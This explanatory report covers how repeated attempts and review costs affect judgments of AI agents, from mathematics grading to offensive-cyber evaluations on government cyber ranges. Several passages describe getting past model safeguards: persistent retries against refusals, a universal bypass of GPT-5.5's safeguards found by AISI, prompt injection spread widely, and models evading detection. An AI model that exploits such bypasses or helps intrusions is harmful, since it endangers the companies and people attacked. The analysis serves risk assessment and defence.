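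Google DeepMind tried to filter results before they reached its experts. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., early 2026) describes how the company's research agent, Aletheia, worked through 700 of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems that a public database listed as open. The problems varied widely in difficulty.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
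| Answers that an AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 |

The AI verifier saved people from grading about 500 answers, but more than two thirds of the answers they did grade were wrong. Another 50 correctly solved a different problem from the one Erdős intended, often a trivial one. People graded about 15 answers for each useful one.

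*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a proof success rate, because some of the 13 solutions already existed in the literature and nobody had confirmed that every problem in the database was open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, or one for every 50 graded answers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that examining 700 problems by hand would be tedious for mathematicians, so the work may still have been worthwhile.

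Formal proofs can now remove much of this grading. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including proofs of all ten that the proof checker Lean can verify. If Aletheia had written its proofs in Lean, the checker would have eliminated the 137 wrong answers in the Erdős study, but not the 50 answers to the wrong question.

Academic conferences face the same pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get less than half as much review time.

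The programme committee had already introduced experimental rules, which it explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). It says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which puts the authors' reputations at risk, and an author has to explain each paper in a video, which takes some effort. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. These rules did not keep the total near 800, though it might have been higher without them. Some of the additional papers may also be good, since AI can now solve open problems in the field.

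### Where the cost models and the records disagree

The biggest disagreement is over how many errors reviewers catch. In the $200 task example, the agent needs a 76% success rate if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but about 89% if the reviewer catches only 44%, as the experts did with the AI ratings. That is almost as much as it would need with no review. A $60 review isn't worthwhile at any success rate if the reviewer catches less than 34% of errors, and reviewers in the first half of the Python experiment caught 28%.

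The researchers planted the errors in those experiments and meant the Python defects to be hard to see. If half of an agent's errors were obvious and a reviewer caught all of those plus 39% of the rest, the reviewer would catch about 70% of all errors, and the agent would have to succeed about 82% of the time. The 80% assumption is therefore optimistic for code that passes its tests but could be reasonable for work in which most mistakes are easy to see.

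The models also differ from the records on how long review takes. Experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* study took 27% as long to assess a result as to do the work themselves. METR's developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and many agent pull requests close within minutes. Lijo's ideal reviewer adjusts the length of each check to the risk of error, but the people in the Python experiment were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. The quick merges fit better with the model by Huang and colleagues, in which workers who bear only part of the harm from an error may delegate work without checking it.

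Finally, reviewers can be scarce, but in the models a company can buy review at a fixed price. curl had seven people to read its security reports, and few mathematicians can judge a new proof about an Erdős problem. When submissions double, the extra ones wait, get less attention or push out other work, and none of this burden falls on the people who sent them. A company that runs its own agents can avoid the problem by limiting the number of results it sends to reviewers. An open-source project or a conference has to get outsiders to limit what they send, for instance by ending payments or requiring a video.

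## Repeated attempts in assessing the risk of attacks

The harm from an attacker's failures can also fall on other people. A company will switch off an agent that gets 99 requests in 100 wrong, but a criminal whose agent fails to break into 99 companies may still make money if it gets into the hundredth. Customers want to know how often an agent succeeds when asked once, while assessors of dangerous capabilities want to know whether it can succeed at least once in as many attempts as an attacker could make.

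An attacker often doesn't need a reviewer to identify a successful attempt. Intruders who get into a network know they have succeeded because they can read its files. The attacker can therefore get the full pass@k, whereas a business would get only what its verifier recovers. Defenders can make success harder to recognise with decoys, such as fake records that an intruder mistakes for real ones.

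Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%, so attackers have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance down to 1%, the defence would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

Attackers can also try many targets. Suppose an agent always fails against 99 companies in 100 and always succeeds against the other one. Trying each of the 100 once is enough to break into the vulnerable company, and repeated attempts against the same company don't help. A randomly chosen company faces a 1% risk, but a government responsible for 10,000 companies should expect about 100 break-ins if the agent attacks them all.

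### Expected cost per success

Money may be the main limit on an attacker who can retry freely. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, therefore proposes in *When Success Rates Mislead* to report the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It gives two examples from its own challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
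|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% can still be dangerous, because many criminals can afford the $224 that each success costs. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. A business would pay much more at the same success rate if a person had to check every run. At $60 per check, as in the $200 task, each success would cost about $3,750, nearly all of it for review.

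The expected cost is an average, so an attacker may spend more or less before succeeding. Spending $224 buys 58 runs and a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs, or about $670.

The estimate can also be very imprecise when successes are rare. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the figure came from such a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

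Without any successes, an evaluator can't calculate the expected cost of a success but can still set a lower limit on it. By the same rule as for failure-free runs, zero successes in n runs put the success rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An evaluator who spends $10,000 without a success can therefore conclude that the expected cost is above about $3,300, while one who stops after $2 can conclude only that it is above about 67 cents. For this reason, Irregular wants reports of unsolved challenges to include the amount spent. Prices also fall, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year.

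The cost per success depends on when the attacker abandons a run. In the second of Irregular's challenges, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because they ended when the agent reached its goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965.

Stopping too early is also expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which the UK's AISI and Irregular gave each attempt a much larger budget than usual. The cost per success is high with very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even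 at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

One long attempt and many short ones can give very different results for the same total number of tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each, which would succeed at least once 72% of the time if every attempt at every task had the same 5% chance. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks, repeated short attempts will never solve the rest.

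### Government tests on simulated networks

AISI runs agents on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to take it over completely. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model had completed it before AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

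Later tests used the same network and then harder ones.

| Reported | Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
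| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from OpenAI's system card for that model. Shah (2026) quotes AISI's figures for the newer Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

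Kimi K3's result came from a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) places Kimi K3 well below the best US models, which completed The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. A customer would see a large difference in quality, but an attacker who can retry would need an average of only ten attempts per success at a true success rate of 10%, compared with between one and two at 70%.

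Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so people can download it and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't count their attempts or block their accounts. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the tests.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that a model can't do something. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, so Kimi K3 or GPT-5.5 could easily have been recorded as unable to complete the network in the same test. The token budget per attempt also matters. AISI reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts at 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, and an evaluator might have taken those failures as strong evidence of safety.

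Rob Bowley's blog post on the first Mythos results, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, shows how the cost per success can change the conclusion. Bowley estimates that one Mythos Preview run cost roughly $880, based on an older model's costs and the difference in price. With 3 successes in 10 runs, each success would cost between $2,900 and $3,500. Bowley puts a human expert's cost at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. If the work takes 20 hours, as AISI now estimates, the same hourly rates give $2,500 to $3,800, so the model already cost about as much as the expert. The comparison may not matter to a criminal who has no expert to hire.

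### Twelve successes in twelve attempts

Zero Energy is a harder network than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

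GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a median of 42.6 hours and $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 attempts on record because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Since no completed attempt failed, the expected cost per success for each model is its average cost per run.

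Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes from these conditions that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. More attempts under the same conditions would not have changed that, because even 1,000 successes in runs that began with the extra access would not show how often the model succeeds without it.

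Twelve successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 78% under the test's conditions. A company would need far more evidence before letting an agent make payments unattended. For a risk assessment, the result is already very strong, because it means that even an attacker who gets only one try would probably succeed under those conditions.

In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. News reports also describe Zero Energy as hardened. The two findings may not conflict, since testers mean different things by "hardened". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that companies don't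 agree on what counts as best practice in security.

### How many attempts developers count

Unlike most benchmark scores today, developers' scores for dangerous capabilities have often been the chance of at least one success in k attempts, but developers have used different values of k. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the system cards in which developers describe their models' safety tests. In one common test, the capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported pass@12 on these challenges and Anthropic reported pass@30. An agent with a 5% chance on every challenge would have a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%, so readers couldn't compare the two companies' scores directly.

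Pass@k fits these challenges because finding the hidden text proves that an attempt worked. For multiple-choice questions about biological risks, OpenAI instead used a majority vote over 32 answers. A novice can't tell which of 32 answers to a hard biology question is right, and finding out in a laboratory would be slow and expensive. The majority vote is therefore closer to what a novice could get from the model than the best of 32 answers would be. The right measure for a dangerous capability depends on whether the person misusing the model can recognise a success.

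OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.5 includes both single and repeated attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model AISI had tested, but the second-highest pass@1. The margins of error were between 13 and 20 percentage points, so neither ranking is certain.

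The safety frameworks that determine what developers do with such results mostly don't specify k. The frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a company has to add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum collected the hacking thresholds its members had in place in January 2026, and none includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a cost. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, for example, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Read literally, this threshold requires only one success on each of many systems, however many attempts that takes. One of Meta's thresholds mentions "reliable exploitation" of such flaws, which suggests a stricter requirement, but it doesn't define "reliable".

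A company could make its threshold more precise by stating a budget, for instance by counting a capability as present if a success costs less than $10,000, including failed attempts. Irregular recommends basing the limit on what the relevant attackers can afford. The choice of k hardly matters for the Astra models, because they succeeded in every completed attempt on Zero Energy. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. Precise limits matter more for models like Kimi K3, which succeed once in ten attempts.

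Developers also have to choose k when they test safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent try, a persistent user could still get past the newer model's refusals but would need more attempts. The chance of succeeding at least once would be 51% in eight requests and 90% in 26, compared with 65% in two requests to GPT-5.6 Sol.

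Repeated attempts also matter in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that another person's agent will follow them. An attacker can spread these instructions widely, so customers need to know how often at least one of 10 or 100 attempts succeeds, as well as how often a single attempt does.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

These calculations all assume that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money. Irregular limits its measure to attackers for whom that is roughly true, such as criminals who try many poorly defended targets. A failed attempt against one important system can alert its defenders and lead them to strengthen it or permanently close the route the attacker used. For a government spying on another government, discovery can also have legal or political consequences. For an operation that allows only one try, the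 relevant measure is pass@1.

Most real cases probably lie between unlimited retries and a single try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability d, because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. An attacker who continues until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This is the formula for the accuracy of a verifier that accepts every correct attempt, with d in place of the false positive rate. Neither formula depends on the number of attempts.

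| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | p = 1% | p = 30% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% | 95% |
| 100% | 1% | 30% | 90% |

Defenders who detect only one in ten failed attempts will usually stop an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, but will almost never stop one that succeeds 90% of the time. The objection that attackers can't retry freely was therefore a good reason to discount a result such as 1 success in 10 attempts. It is a much weaker reason to discount 12 successes in 12 attempts, although an attacker would first have to achieve that rate on a network with active defenders.

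Active defenders can also lower p itself by interrupting attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Irregular's figures suggest that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% on evasion challenges and GPT-6 Astra 52%, while the average for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells this kind of defence, so its figures need independent confirmation. At a 55% success rate, an attacker with five independent tries and no penalty for failure would still succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the defender would also have to penalize failed attempts.

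A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also raise d. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says the company reviews accounts that show signs of misuse and can limit their access, suspend them or ban them. GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts considered higher-risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also watch for repeated probing. Someone who keeps trying on such a service would then have worse odds with each try than the 8.5% for a single request suggests. These measures don't protect against people who run an open-weight model themselves.

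Attackers with many possible targets are harder to deter, because being shut out of one company doesn't stop them from trying the next. Irregular adds that attackers are difficult to identify, so many face few consequences. Detection is more useful when companies share what they learn from a failed attack, because a warning from one company can help the others block the same route.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

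Attempts on the same target are rarely independent, and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show how far this reduces the gain from retries. If the model had a 66.7% chance on every expert-level task, its pass@5 would be 99.6%, but it was 90.5%. GPT-5.4's pass@5 would have been 97.6% instead of 71.4%. Retries helped both models, but not on tasks they were unable to do. The percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 never solved two and GPT-5.4 never solved six.

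If the 99% defence rate is an average over targets of varying difficulty, the 63% risk from 100 attempts is an upper estimate. For example, if attacks on one company in 100 always succeed and attacks on the others always fail, the risk to a randomly chosen company stays at 1% even after 100 attempts.

Shared causes can also help the attacker. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a single way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. After that, the refusal rate for separate requests was a poor measure of the remaining protection. OpenAI then made several updates, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked because of a configuration problem. An assessment of safeguards needs to include the effort required to find one method that works repeatedly, as well as the success rate of separate requests.

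A success rate measured on one set of flaws may not carry over to others. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. An attack on a target with old, unrepaired flaws would be closer to the first test, and an attack on a company that installs updates promptly would be closer to the second.

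### What defenders gain from repeated attempts

Defenders can retry too, and they meet the conditions for best-of-k more easily on their own systems than an attacker does. They can search a copy of the software, where a failed attempt does no harm and doesn't get them locked out. AISI tried several models on a test copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the live ones, and every model found problems worth fixing.

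The extra attempts are worthwhile only if the defender can easily confirm a find. For example, software can check a reported crash by running the program again on the same input. An agent that finds a real, reproducible crash in 1% of runs at $1 each would then produce about ten confirmed crashes for $1,000, and nobody would have to read the other 990 results. The reports that overwhelmed curl's maintainers came without such a check.

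For this task, the defender needs less from the agent than the attacker does. The original version of ExploitBench records how far a model gets with each of 41 flaws, from early steps such as reproducing a crash to complete control of the program. A developer can start on a fix once the crash is confirmed, while an attacker usually has to get much further. In CAISI's July tests, the most capable models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

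Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run of an agent has a 1% chance of finding any given one. With 300 runs, an attacker is practically certain to find at least one. If the defender makes 300 runs first and fixes everything found, the attacker's chance falls to 38%. If the defender makes 600 runs, it falls to about 2%. The defender's runs help less if the attacker has a better model, or if some flaws are so hard to find that only an attacker who makes more runs than the defender finds them.

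OpenAI has used this approach on other companies' software. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find previously unknown flaws, including two in Chrome's JavaScript software that were dangerous in combination. Google confirmed the problem by fixing it. OpenAI also gives verified defenders access to abilities it blocks for other users, so that the safeguards that slow attackers hinder defenders less.

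It is harder to check that a flaw is fixed than that it exists. Running the crashing input again shows whether that crash is gone, but not whether a slightly different input still triggers the flaw or whether the patch broke something else. The agents' patches that passed tests but failed the maintainers' review had similar problems. Customers also have to install the fix, and an attacker can use the flaw against them until they do.

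An intruder knows whether an attack worked, but defenders watching a live network have no comparable check. They have to pick out real attacks from harmless activity and failed attempts, and Irregular notes that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, and an agent correctly classifies 99% of both attacks and harmless alerts, about 10 of the 11 alerts it flags in every 1,000 will be false. Asking the same agent again helps little if it repeats its mistakes, so a person has to investigate.
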